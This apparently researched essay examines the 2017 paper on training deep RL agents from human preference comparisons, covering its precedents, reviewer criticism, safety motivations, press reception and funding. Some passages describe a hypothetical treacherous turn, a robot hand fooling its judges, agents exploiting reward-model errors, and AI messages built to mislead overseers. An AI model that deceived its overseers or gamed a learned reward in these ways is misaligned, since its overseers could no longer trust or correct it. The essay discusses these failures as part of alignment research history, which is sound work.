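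The 2016 method also limited how far the policy could move in one update, using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. TRPO, which Christiano and colleagues used for the robots, limits its updates in much the same way. The remaining differences between the 2016 and 2017 work were mostly in scale and in who or what judged the behavior. The 2016 utility function was linear, with up to 700 features. A program compared whole runs, and the tasks were a small grid, a bicycle, a pendulum and a two-link robot.

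| Work | Feedback | What the system learned | How it found a policy | Judges in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, from 2009 | Ratings of live behaviour | Reward model | Took the action with the highest predicted reward | People |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Comparisons of actions | Ranking of actions | Took the top-ranked action | Simulated |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Comparisons of short clips | The policy itself | Took the most probable policy | Simulated |
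| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Comparisons of whole runs | Linear utility function | Evolutionary search | Simulated |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Comparisons of whole runs | Linear utility function | RL or evolutionary search | Simulated on the benchmarks |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Comparisons of whole runs | Linear utility function | RL with limited updates | Simulated |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Comparisons of short clips | Neural-network reward model | Deep RL | People and simulated |

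No earlier row matches the last one, but every entry in it except the deep networks has a close precedent in the rows above.

Specialists took a similar view of the paper. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, published in the month of the conference, gave it one row in a table of fifteen approaches. One column lists what each approach requires, such as a known model of how the world responds, a finite set of actions, or a policy of a fixed mathematical form. The column is empty for only two approaches, the 2017 paper and the 2016 paper that Reviewer 3 named. By these criteria, the 2017 paper avoided the restrictions on most earlier work, but the 2016 paper had already done so. The survey's authors were hardly neutral, since they were Akrour and the three people who wrote the 2016 paper. However, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues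 (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also present RLHF as building on preference-based RL, with many of its basic techniques coming from control and robotics.

### A result that looked too good

Reviewer 3 also distrusted one of the findings. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons had slightly outscored agents trained on the real reward. A synthetic comparison discards information by recording only which clip earned more, so the reviewer expected agents trained on comparisons to do "strictly worse". The reviewer did not accept the explanation that the learned reward was smoother, and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

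The reviewer was right that the real reward contains all the information about the goal, but a training algorithm may still be slow to find good behaviour with it. A less accurate reward can produce a higher score in the same training time if it gives the agent more useful feedback along the way.

The 2017 method could produce such hints by accident. Suppose a clip lasts 25 steps and the real reward is 1 on the last step and 0 on the others. Because the comparison depends only on the clip's total reward, a reward model that gives 0.04 to each step predicts the same answer as one that gives 1 to the last step, but it also encourages the agent on the earlier steps. Christiano and colleagues had something like this in mind when they suggested that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped".

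It is unclear whether extra hints from the learned reward explain the gap with ordinary RL. Most of the robot tasks already reward the agent at every step, for instance for forward speed, which leaves less room for such hints than a single reward at the end would. The two more mundane possible explanations in the conference version, the scale of the rewards and the bonus for acting randomly, have nothing to do with preferences. Giving ordinary RL the same rescaling and bonus would show whether the gap closes, but none of the paper's six ablations did this.

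Reviewer 1 guessed instead that people may judge how promising a situation is, as well as the reward earned so far. That could explain why human feedback did so well on Ant and Enduro, but it cannot explain the synthetic result, because the program that made those comparisons used only the reward inside the clip.

The authors' explanation is possible but unproven, and Reviewer 3 was entitled to ask for more. In Rahtz's Pong run, the reward model learned to reward hitting the ball, which shows that accidental shaping can occur, though in a different game with a sparser reward. The paper's main claim does not depend on whether the explanation is right. Christiano and colleagues had set out to do nearly as well as ordinary RL without seeing the reward, and a small unexplained advantage on the robot tasks does not undermine that result.

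### How hard the extension was

Reviewer 2's remark that there were no major difficulties is the weakest part of the sceptical case. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues tried a standard RL algorithm on the bicycle task with a learned utility function. It failed to produce a decent controller, so they switched to evolutionary search. RL against a learned reward could evidently fail even on a problem with four state variables.

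Clips that begin in different situations were another obstacle. If a judge prefers one clip, the agent may have acted better in it or may just have started from a better position. Wilson and colleagues avoided the problem by restarting their simulator from the same state for both clips. The 2017 survey stated that no algorithm known to its authors could handle different starting states. Yet the clips in the 2017 paper almost never started from the same state, and the method still worked. (The survey's authors had submitted it in December 2016 and revised it the following November, so the sentence may be a leftover.)

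The largest change was in how the system described behaviour. In their preprint, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the Paris group had worked with at most four degrees of freedom in continuous tasks and with a reward that was linear in hand-coded features. Their own robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and their Atari agents used no hand-coded features. The description is a little unfair to *APRIL*, which formed its "kinds of situation" by automatically grouping similar sensor readings and needed no knowledge of the task. But such grouping is easy when the state is a car's position and speed. It is harder with Atari screens, which have thousands of pixels, because two nearly identical screens may differ in an important detail, such as which side of the paddle the ball is on.

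A compact description also let the earlier systems learn from so few answers. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^{15}=32{,}768$ possible goals, so they are enough only if the system starts with a short list of candidates or a simple formula. A neural network that starts from pixels has to learn which features of the image matter as well as which behavior people prefer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Paris group but used less than ten times as much human time, because a clip is much quicker to judge than a whole run.

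In a talk at the end of 2024, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) called the 2017 system one of the first deep versions of preference-based RL and listed the "concessions" that made it possible. Earlier systems had worked out which behaviour would be most informative and then produced it for the user to judge. The 2017 system picked pairs from whatever its policy was already doing, and measured its own uncertainty crudely, with three networks. As a result, deep methods need 500 or more judgements, which Akrour considers unrealistic for a single user and orders of magnitude more than older methods needed. Christiano and colleagues spread the work over several contractors, but doing so gives up on learning one person's tastes. Akrour wants to help individual farmers manage their crops, and the older methods had an advantage for that purpose.

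### When scale is the contribution

At least one reader initially dismissed the paper because it relied on human labour, not because it seemed unoriginal. In a reading-group post from January 2021, the reader recalled reacting with "Ugh" and skipping it. Using human feedback had seemed "a step backwards" from systems that learn by themselves, and it brought to mind the years people had spent labelling datasets by hand. The reader had since decided that the paper was "a big deal", having concluded that fixed rewards would have to give way to rewards that people keep correcting. A thousand judgements per task still seemed a lot, but the reader noted that the agents had started with no prior knowledge and that training them beforehand on knowledge of the world should reduce the number. This is one person's recollection, so it doesn't establish how common the initial reaction was.

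Scaling up a known idea is a minor contribution when informed people already expect it to work and the larger version does the same job as the small one. The first condition partly held in 2017. Christiano and colleagues described their work as part of a "recent trend" of scaling up ways to learn rewards, and cited work from 2016 and 2017 on inverse RL and imitation learning with large networks. Someone following that trend would have seen deep preference learning as a natural next step, even if the details were hard to get right.

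The sceptics' argument is weak on the second condition. The older systems worked where a short list of quantities captured what mattered, such as the angle and speed of a pole on a cart. A reward model that finds its own features can also learn tasks for which nobody has such a list. Removing the need for a list did more than let the method handle larger versions of the old tasks, because that requirement had ruled out most of the things people might want to teach.

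Deep RL researchers had valued this kind of step before. The Deep Q-Network combined a neural network with Q-learning, a method from around 1990, and researchers regard it as a landmark. But it also reached human-level scores on many games, which made it obvious that scale had achieved something. Christiano and colleagues mostly came close to the results of ordinary RL, so readers had to care that the agent had never seen the score to recognize the advance.

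Reviewers 2 and 3 were therefore right that the algorithm contained few new ideas, and Reviewer 3 fairly called it "incremental". The paper's importance depended on whether there were valuable tasks that people could judge but not score, and that were too complex for hand-made features. Neither reviewer discussed this. The paper's own examples of behaviour without a score were a backflip, a run on one leg and a car that kept level with the traffic, none of which had a practical use.

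## The view that the paper was an important step for AI safety

Reviewers 2 and 3 judged the paper by how much of its algorithm was new. But Paul Christiano, the first author, wanted to show that people's judgements could train a modern AI system at an affordable cost, and he did not need a new algorithm for that. As long as researchers believed that even the simplest form of human oversight was impractical, few of them would work on its harder problems.

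### Christiano's plan

Christiano explained his motives in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 essay defending the work against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He had first written about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and then train it to take highly rated actions. The alternatives he had in mind included writing down human values as a mathematical function, or formally defining what it means for a machine to have little impact on the world.

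He expected the simple version to have problems because consequences are hard to judge. Anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, but someone reading a long computer program may miss a security flaw, and training would then reward the flawed program. He also worried about a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it can do serious harm, then acts too quickly for anyone to correct it. People rating its earlier behaviour might see no sign of the danger.

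One possible remedy Christiano had in mind was *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits a hard question into easier parts, has copies of the current AI system answer them, and combines the answers into a better judgement than the person could have reached alone. The system then trains on those judgements, and the cycle repeats. Another was *adversarial training*, which means searching for situations where the system misbehaves and training it on them.

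These remedies also depend on expensive human judgements. Christiano says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on such judgements was impractical for "more boring reasons" than the ones that worried him. They therefore had little interest in how the approach might fail in a very capable system.

The 2017 paper answered the boring objection, because each task needed no more than a few hours of human time. Christiano also wanted a working system that people could study. He argued in the essay that it is hard to interest anyone in speculative problems that human feedback would not fix when nobody has built a system with human feedback or observed those problems. The result mattered for other research because much of the earlier alignment work was necessary only if learning from people required far too many judgements.

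At first, Christiano considered using only synthetic feedback, which would have been enough to show that an agent can learn from a practical number of comparisons. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using human judges from the start would be more compelling. This was good advice, because human judges set the paper apart from most earlier preference-based RL and could teach behaviour for which no score existed. They were also fooled when the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, which was the kind of oversight failure that Christiano wanted others to take seriously.

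Christiano wrote this account more than five years later, during a debate about whether the work had been a mistake, so hindsight may have influenced it. But Amodei gave a similar explanation in the summer of 2017.

### Amodei's case for learning goals

About three weeks after the paper came out, Wiblin interviewed Amodei for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social benefit (*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, 2017). OpenAI then had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third researcher about to join. Amodei said most of his colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted anyone could do useful work on it yet. He hoped to change their minds with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and then with the 2017 paper.

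Amodei looked for small present-day problems with the same structure as large future ones. Nobody could experiment on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, because nobody could build it. But researchers could study a simple agent in a video game, which can also have the wrong goal. Amodei compared this approach with RL, a framework that covers programs that cross a grid as well as programs that play Go. He wanted safety research to have the same range, with experiments at every stage, because he thought people could easily fool themselves with long chains of reasoning about AI.

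The 2017 paper fitted this strategy because goals get harder to write down as tasks get closer to ordinary life. In chess or Go, a short script can determine who has won, and a program can play millions of games scored by that script. Amodei contrasted these games with carrying on a conversation, or being an effective personal assistant who makes someone's life easier without revealing private information to their boss. A programmer would need a very long time to describe a good conversation in full and would probably make mistakes, while a short description would leave out most of what matters. A system that learns the goal from people's choices doesn't need a written description.

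The method was limited because a choice between two clips carries only about one bit of information. The 900 comparisons for the backflip therefore contained roughly as much information as a sentence of 110 characters. The rest of the information needed to learn the backflip had to come from the clips themselves and from the kinds of patterns that a neural network learns easily. More complicated goals would need many more comparisons, richer feedback, or a system that started with a good deal of information about the subject. Amodei, who was aware of the problem, suggested in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* that people might give feedback in words or point to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

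*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a set of notes from July 2017, contains another version of the argument. Amodei divided intelligence into making predictions, acting on them, and having complex goals, and said researchers had concentrated on the first two. He feared that AGI might arrive while people still had little practice in specifying complicated goals, so he wanted work on goals to keep pace with the rest of machine learning. He thought the danger would be greater if AGI required only extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling", because there would be less time to catch up.

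The blogger who took the notes asked why this work needed altruistic researchers, given that companies also want their systems to follow instructions. Amodei replied that safety research has short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so companies will tend to do too little of it. He added that there were many more promising research directions than researchers, so which ones were pursued depended a good deal on what individual researchers found interesting.

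He made modest claims for the paper, calling it "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem when he spoke to Wiblin. The method still had to scale, and an AI system might learn to trick the people judging it. He also accepted that future systems might be so different that the work would be irrelevant to safety. Even then, he would have done useful machine learning research, and if the work did matter, starting early would be very valuable.

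Leike and colleagues at DeepMind put more weight on control. They wrote that a person who keeps giving feedback can notice and correct unwanted behaviour, and called this "a crucial part of any safety system". They also emphasised that the person needs no technical training.

### Who agreed that it mattered

Reviewer 1, the most favourable of the NIPS reviewers, recommended accepting the paper by Christiano and colleagues but did not mention safety. The reviewer thought the paper addressed an important problem, how to do RL when the reward function is unclear, with an interesting approach, well-conducted experiments and promising results. The reviewer noted that it contained little theory and no guarantees, but expected it to "get a lot of attention from the community". The reviewer also asked how closely the learned reward matched the real one, since this would matter for extending the method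 to other domains, but did not say which domains.

The warmest praise came from a donor who reviewed each year's AI safety research to help other donors decide where to give. In December 2017, the donor wrote only three sentences about the paper but called it "possibly my favourite paper of the year". The donor liked that the system worked significantly better than expected and that OpenAI and DeepMind were cooperating. The donor also saw the paper as an application of Christiano's ideas about bootstrapping, in which people train one AI system and that system trains another.

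This last reason slightly overstates the paper's contribution. A person trains the reward model, which then trains the policy, but the policy never helps the person judge anything harder. In Christiano's larger plan, that help would allow oversight to keep up with more capable systems. The paper supplied the component that such a plan could build on.

The donor had previously found Christiano's proposals interesting but remote from mainstream machine learning. By the end of 2017, after seeing several practical papers on imitation learning, the donor considered iterative training a promising way to bring safety into the mainstream. This mattered a great deal to the donor, who believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work and that campaigning to the general public might even do harm.

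Christiano's general approach also had support at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety research. In 2017, the grant-maker leading its technical safety work compared two research directions. One, pursued by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was to find a complete mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason. The other was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. The grant-maker gave MIRI's theoretical work about a 10 percent chance of being significantly helpful, and was roughly 75 percent confident that other research, especially on learning from people, was more promising.

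That judgement relied heavily on Christiano's writing, including his argument that a system need not understand human preferences perfectly. Even a system with a vague idea of what people want could guess that they would not want to be killed or manipulated, and that they would want it to ask when in doubt. Christiano pictured the right interpretation of human preferences at the centre of a huge crater of interpretations that are good enough. A system that landed anywhere in the crater would keep consulting people and gradually get closer to what they wanted.

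The Atari experiments give this argument limited support. A roughly correct reward was good enough in those experiments, but only as long as people kept correcting it. Agents in Atari games also have no way to stop people from correcting the reward, whereas a treacherous turn would involve an AI doing so.

### Safety researchers who were not persuaded

Some people who heard Amodei's case thought the paper was ordinary machine learning and could not see how it connected to AGI. Amodei told Wiblin that the team would write another paper to make the connection clearer. The doubt was reasonable, because the experiments gave no way to tell a safety technique from a convenient way to train agents, and the paper's opening presented the method as both. The case for safety depended on later steps that nobody had taken yet.

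MIRI's researchers disagreed more deeply with this kind of work. They thought that apparently small mistakes early in the design of an advanced AI system could make it extremely hard to align later. They compared this to a decision from the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security flaws decades later. On this view, researchers are unlikely to be able to patch together a way of directing a machine's reasoning late in development. They first need to understand what it means for a machine to reason well, and training an agent from human choices does not provide that understanding.

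Amodei thought that MIRI's kind of work might become more productive once people knew how it fitted with neural networks, but he was suspicious of research that experiments could not correct. The two sides also disagreed about what future AI would look like. The grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, for instance, thought MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would probably resemble existing machine learning. The systems that followed were neural networks, which supports Amodei's choice of subject but does not show that human feedback can control much more capable versions.

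Another critic was more pessimistic than either Christiano or MIRI. Under Christiano's scheme, people might have to judge messages from highly capable AI systems under time pressure, and some of those messages might be designed to mislead them. The critic doubted that people could reason reliably about their own values in such conditions. The critic also expected AI systems that respected complicated human values to be at a competitive disadvantage, because they would cost more to design, run and secure than systems that did not. Both objections were to Christiano's wider programme, not to the Atari experiments. The robot hand was still a small example of the first objection, although it misled its judges unintentionally.

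The donor who admired the paper had a different reservation about the field, writing that work that makes present-day systems behave better without addressing the main problems of AI safety "probably accelerates unsafe human-level AI". The donor declined to name papers in this category, but evidently did not include the 2017 paper. A reader who rejected Christiano's larger plan could easily have included it, because without that plan the paper mainly offered a way to train AI systems on a wider range of tasks.

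These critics could accept the experimental evidence that learning from human choices was practical and still think it did not address the dangerous part of the problem. Christiano himself thought the simple method might prove totally unworkable for very capable systems, but unlike the critics, he believed it was the right place to start.

### Robot rebellions and rival laboratories

Journalists mostly covered the paper as a story about dangerous machines and two famous laboratories working together. Wired's headline was "Two Giants Of AI Team Up To Head Off The Robot Apocalypse". Patel wrote in *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*, on the news site Inverse, that the study was about how to keep autonomous systems from rebelling. Engadget's 7 July article began with robots that might exterminate or subjugate humanity, and ended with the hope that such collaborations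 could stop machines from becoming smart enough to destroy everyone.

This was close to the image Amodei had been trying to escape. He told Wiblin that many machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about malevolent machines attacking their creators, or worried that discussing it would encourage such fears. Axios reprinted a quotation from the Wired story in which he said that the best response to worries about AI was to study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today". His favourite headline, from The Verge, was about what a "back flipping noodle" could teach people about AI safety.

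The Register's article of 13 June was more sober. It explained that RL can be dangerous when the programmed goal is wrong, compared the backflipping robot to a "bendy lamp post", and included OpenAI's warning that the system is only as good as its human judges. Three days later, AI Business' *OpenAI & DeepMind Team Up on AI Regulation* (2017) used much of the same text under a new introduction about the need for regulation, although the paper proposed a training method and no rules. Futurism's *Humans Teaching Robots* emphasized that the teachers needed no technical skills, and said that their feedback both helped AI learn and improved safety and control.

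Some explanations made the method seem more like direct supervision than it was. Engadget contrasted it with letting an AI system work out a solution on its own, but the agents still learned by trial and error, and people influenced only the reward. Patel wrote that conventional RL had taken two hours to produce an awkward backflip, but OpenAI's researchers had spent those two hours writing a reward function for it. The mistake made the benefit of human feedback look like faster training, when the reason for using it was to save human effort.

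Engadget gave an everyday example of a badly specified goal, in which someone tidies a bedroom by pushing everything on the floor into a closet. But it concluded that the new method was not widely applicable because the feedback was "much too time consuming". The Register warned that feedback could become expensive for more complex tasks, such as cooking a meal or sending emails. The researchers saw making human feedback practical as their main achievement, while these journalists saw the time and expense it required as the main drawback. An hour of judging was practical for a research demonstration, but Leike and colleagues agreed that hundreds or thousands of comparisons per task were too many for real-world problems.

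OpenAI said that it and DeepMind planned to keep working together on long-term safety. When Fortune (2017) reported in December on a new set of DeepMind safety tests, it also mentioned the two laboratories' joint research from earlier that year.

### The uses that people foresaw

In The Register's article, Amodei said that the results were limited to very simple environments, but that the method could be useful where a reward is hard to quantify, "such as driving, organizing events, writing, or providing tech support". Writing and technical support are now everyday uses of chatbots trained with RLHF. In July, Amodei gave Wiblin two more examples, conversation and personal assistance.

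Amodei had therefore named much of what ChatGPT would later do, more than five years before its launch. But he listed these tasks, along with driving, as examples of tasks with complicated goals. He did not predict a product or say how an agent would first learn to write. The method needed a system that could already write reasonably well, because an agent that began by choosing words at random, as the Atari agents began by pressing buttons at random, would produce nothing worth comparing. Christiano did plan to try language models next, but the newspaper reports did not mention this.

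Leike and colleagues also suggested that people might one day give feedback through a natural-language interface, which they thought would be a "step-change" in learning from the complexity of human behaviour. For example, a person might tell a robot that its landing was too heavy instead of choosing between two clips. In RLHF for chatbots, the AI system produced the language instead, and people still gave feedback by making comparisons.

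Jessica Yung gave a seminar on the paper at the University of Cambridge in November 2017. In her abstract, she noted that the researchers had taught only physical behaviours, but added that "one can imagine" applying the method to moral values. This idea was speculative, but it was closer to later practice than teaching physical behaviours was, because people who rank a chatbot's answers may judge whether an answer is fair or harmful as well as whether it is correct.

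### How good the admirers' judgement was

Picking out one important paper is less impressive if the same person praised many others that came to little. The donor's reviews allow a rough check, because they cover two years and name favourites in both. For 2016, the donor listed five papers as the most valuable:

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the donor called arguably the best of the year.
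- *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, on how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.
- A paper by Andrew Critch on how programs that can reason about each other's code might cooperate.
- A paper on agents that must predict other agents like themselves, with Jan Leike as its lead author.
- Work by Stuart Armstrong and others on AI systems that people can safely interrupt.

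*Concrete Problems* was a clear success. By the end of 2017, the donor had counted about 95 papers that addressed the problems it described. Interruption also remained an active subject, and the DeepMind tests that Fortune described were partly meant to find out how to turn off an AI system that became dangerous. The other three papers were theoretical, and none has had nearly as much practical influence as RLHF. *Logical Induction* had especially impressed the donor, who a year later found no comparable new result from MIRI and thought one of MIRI's 2017 papers was essentially a more readable version of the earlier work.

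Two of the five papers also shared authors with the 2017 paper (Amodei and Christiano on one, Leike on the other). The donor admitted that liking the new paper was perhaps unsurprising, given who wrote it. The donor was partly betting on the researchers, and that bet turned out well. But the donor ranked papers by their value for reducing the risk from advanced AI, not their usefulness to companies, so the commercial success of RLHF does not settle whether the donor was right about safety.

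The grant-maker at Open Philanthropy made a bolder prediction and wrote that it would be "very surprising" if learning to reason from people did not apply productively to early advanced AI systems. The main reason was that this approach fitted well with existing AI research. If ChatGPT and its successors count as early advanced systems, the prediction was broadly right, since their developers trained them on human examples and judgements. But the prediction was about a family of methods, so it would have come true even if another paper had introduced the version that companies adopted.

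The research that Amodei favored had mixed success. In both July conversations, he recommended more work on transparency, the study of why a neural network produces a particular output, and on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a system fail. Transparency has since grown into a large research field. Amodei had also been excited about Universe, an OpenAI project that let agents play thousands of browser games, because he hoped to use it to study how safely agents behave in unfamiliar settings. But OpenAI was already moving away from Universe by the time of the Wiblin interview. The software had proved hard to combine with machine learning, and Amodei called the project "a little bit ahead of its time".

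## Who paid for the work and where money and staff went next

The donor who praised the paper most warmly gave no money to either laboratory behind it. OpenAI relied on much larger gifts, and DeepMind belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company. In the acknowledgements, Christiano and colleagues thanked both laboratories and the contractors who judged the clips, naming four of the contractors. They mentioned no outside grant.

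### OpenAI's donors and DeepMind's owner

According to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, almost all of OpenAI's income in these years came from contributions:

| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Spending on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $6.7 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $14.6 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $13.2 million |

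OpenAI's best-known donor was Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. At its launch in 2015, OpenAI said that Musk had committed to giving as much as $1 billion over time. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk, under questioning in his lawsuit against the company, said he had actually given $38 million. OpenAI (2024) put his contribution at less than $45 million and said that other donors had given more than $90 million.

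This income was precarious. In late 2017, a few months after the paper came out, OpenAI's leaders were discussing a for-profit company with Musk, who wanted majority ownership and initial control of the board. Musk withheld his funding during the talks, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and operations.

Business Insider reported that DeepMind spent £333.8 million ($433 million) in 2017, about fifteen times as much as OpenAI, and that £200 million of this went on staff. Its revenue covered less than a sixth of its expenses. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reported that its annual loss grew from £302.2 million in 2017 to £470.2 million in 2018. DeepMind's safety research therefore depended on Alphabet's willingness to bear such losses.

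### What the paper cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of a single Atari run but gave no total for the project. The published results allow a rough estimate for the labels. People made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games and 700 for each of eight robot tasks:

$$7\times 5{,}500+8\times 700=44{,}100$$

At three to five seconds per comparison, this comes to between 37 and 61 hours of judging. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, it would have cost roughly $270 to $440. (The researchers did some of the judging themselves, including another 3,000 or so comparisons for the backflip and the other behaviours without a score.)

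The contractors may have earned more than the minimum wage, and the estimate leaves out practice, supervision and failed experiments. Even if they earned five times the minimum wage and the team threw away nine comparisons for every one it published, the labels would have cost about $22,000, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's spending in 2017.

Computing probably cost more than labels over the whole project, because most of the runs used no human judges. For each of seven games, the main Atari results combine one run with human feedback, nine with synthetic feedback and three with ordinary RL. At the researchers' estimate of $25 of computing per run, these 91 runs would have cost about $2,300. The robot experiments, the ablations and any failed attempts would add to this.

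The researchers' time cost even more. OpenAI had about 55 staff in the summer of 2017, so its spending on pay averaged roughly $266,000 per person for the year. If OpenAI's three authors had each spent only one month on the paper, their time would have cost about $65,000, more than a hundred times the estimate for the labels. DeepMind also paid three researchers who worked on the paper.

Pay was the largest cost at each laboratory as a whole too, at about half of OpenAI's spending and 60 percent of DeepMind's. This seems to conflict with testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that it spent roughly $30 million on computing in 2017 (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's tax return for that year lists total spending of $28.7 million, including $14.6 million for pay, so it can have recorded at most about $14 million for computing. Brockman may have misremembered, or counted computing that the return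 leaves out.

Cheap labels mattered to Christiano because they made it affordable to train an agent once the method worked, though they did not make the method cheap to develop. A small grant could have paid for all the human judgements in the paper, but not for six researchers at two leading AI laboratories.

### Grants that came before the paper

Christiano had received an outside grant two years earlier, in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists him among 37 recipients. The institute, a Boston non-profit, planned to give them about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total for this first round at $6.5 million.

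In his project summary, Christiano looked for a middle way between having a person approve every decision and letting a machine pursue a goal without oversight. The system would do what a human operator would have done if involved. He expected two difficulties. The system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator might have to oversee matters too complex to reason about unaided.

The 2017 reward model resembles a simple version of this idea, since it predicts how a person would judge behaviour they never see. The first difficulty also appeared in the Atari experiments, when agents exploited the reward model's mistakes. The institute planned to fund its projects for up to three years, mostly from September 2015, so the grant could have overlapped with the work at OpenAI, but nothing indicates that it paid for the experiments. At most, it helped Christiano develop the ideas behind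 them.

In March 2017, three months before the paper, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. This was the largest grant connected with the paper's authors. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* records the same date and amount. If the first payment arrived in 2017, it made up about 30 percent of OpenAI's contributions that year.

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal. OpenAI could spend the money as it saw fit, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research where there was promising work to do.

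Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money itself. It reasoned that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if AI able to transform society arrived within about 20 years. It also thought that working closely with OpenAI would prepare Open Philanthropy for a wider range of futures than "supporting any particular line of research". It did not mention learning from human feedback when it explained the grant.

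The people behind the paper may have mattered more to the grant than the paper did. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were both its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable laboratories based largely on its technical advisers' views, though it did not say which advisers. Karnofsky could easily have heard about the experiments before March, but even then, the paper and the grant would both have come from the same small circle of people, rather than the grant being a response to a finished result.

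Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review at the end of the three years, so the paper could have helped OpenAI win a second grant. But OpenAI's non-profit received only $2.7 million from all its donors in 2020, so it cannot have received another $10 million that year. It had set up a for-profit company in 2019 and no longer relied mainly on gifts. Karnofsky stayed on the board after the payments ended, and the non-profit's tax return for 2021 still lists him as a director.

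### A result that did attract money

In 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations. It changed its mind sooner than expected, largely because a machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field. Open Philanthropy had found nobody else of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

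Most of the arguments from Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. It decided only that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable, partly because the research was so different from other work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, because by then it had made several other grants in the field.

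MIRI received $1.25 million a year, an eighth of what OpenAI received, but the money was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. One expert's enthusiasm could therefore determine whether MIRI hired more researchers. Even the most favourable review of the 2017 paper could not have had a similar effect on OpenAI or DeepMind.

### Why admiration did not become donations

In December 2017, the donor who admired the paper made significant donations to MIRI and to the Global Catastrophic Risks Institute, a small group that studies AI and other threats to humanity. The donor also made a much smaller donation to AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive. None of these organisations had worked on the paper.

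The donor compared what each organisation had produced during the year with what it had spent, then considered what extra money would achieve. The paper came up in a separate part of the review, on related work by others, and the donor never assessed OpenAI or DeepMind as places to give. The donor thought the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had good research and a promising team, but gave it nothing because it had enough money for the time being.

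The organizations' budgets explain the choice. The Global Catastrophic Risks Institute spent about $117,000 in 2017, AI Impacts had around $60,000 a year, and MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million. A $10,000 gift would have been more than 8 percent of the Global Catastrophic Risks Institute's annual spending, but about 0.03 percent of OpenAI's.

The donor thought MIRI's published papers made 2017 something of a "down year", but still gave to it because hardly anyone else would do that kind of research if MIRI did not. Deep RL had no shortage of researchers or backers. Large funders also had trouble finding projects to fund. The donor noted that the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes other people's donations, had made one fairly small AI safety grant and kept the other 96 percent of its money.

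Donations are therefore a poor guide to how highly people rated the 2017 paper. Someone could think it the best safety research of the year and still reasonably donate elsewhere. Outside praise for a rich laboratory's work could still affect which problems other researchers chose and where they wanted to work, but the laboratory's managers decided how many people would continue it.

### What the laboratories did next

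OpenAI's first investment after the paper was RL-Teacher, a package so short that it cannot have cost much to prepare. It helped other researchers and, unlike the grants, depended directly on the paper.

Staff were a larger commitment. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, eager to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. Irving may have been the third safety researcher Amodei was expecting in early July. The paper had appeared only in mid-June, so Irving had probably decided to join before its public reception could influence him, although he may have known about the work.

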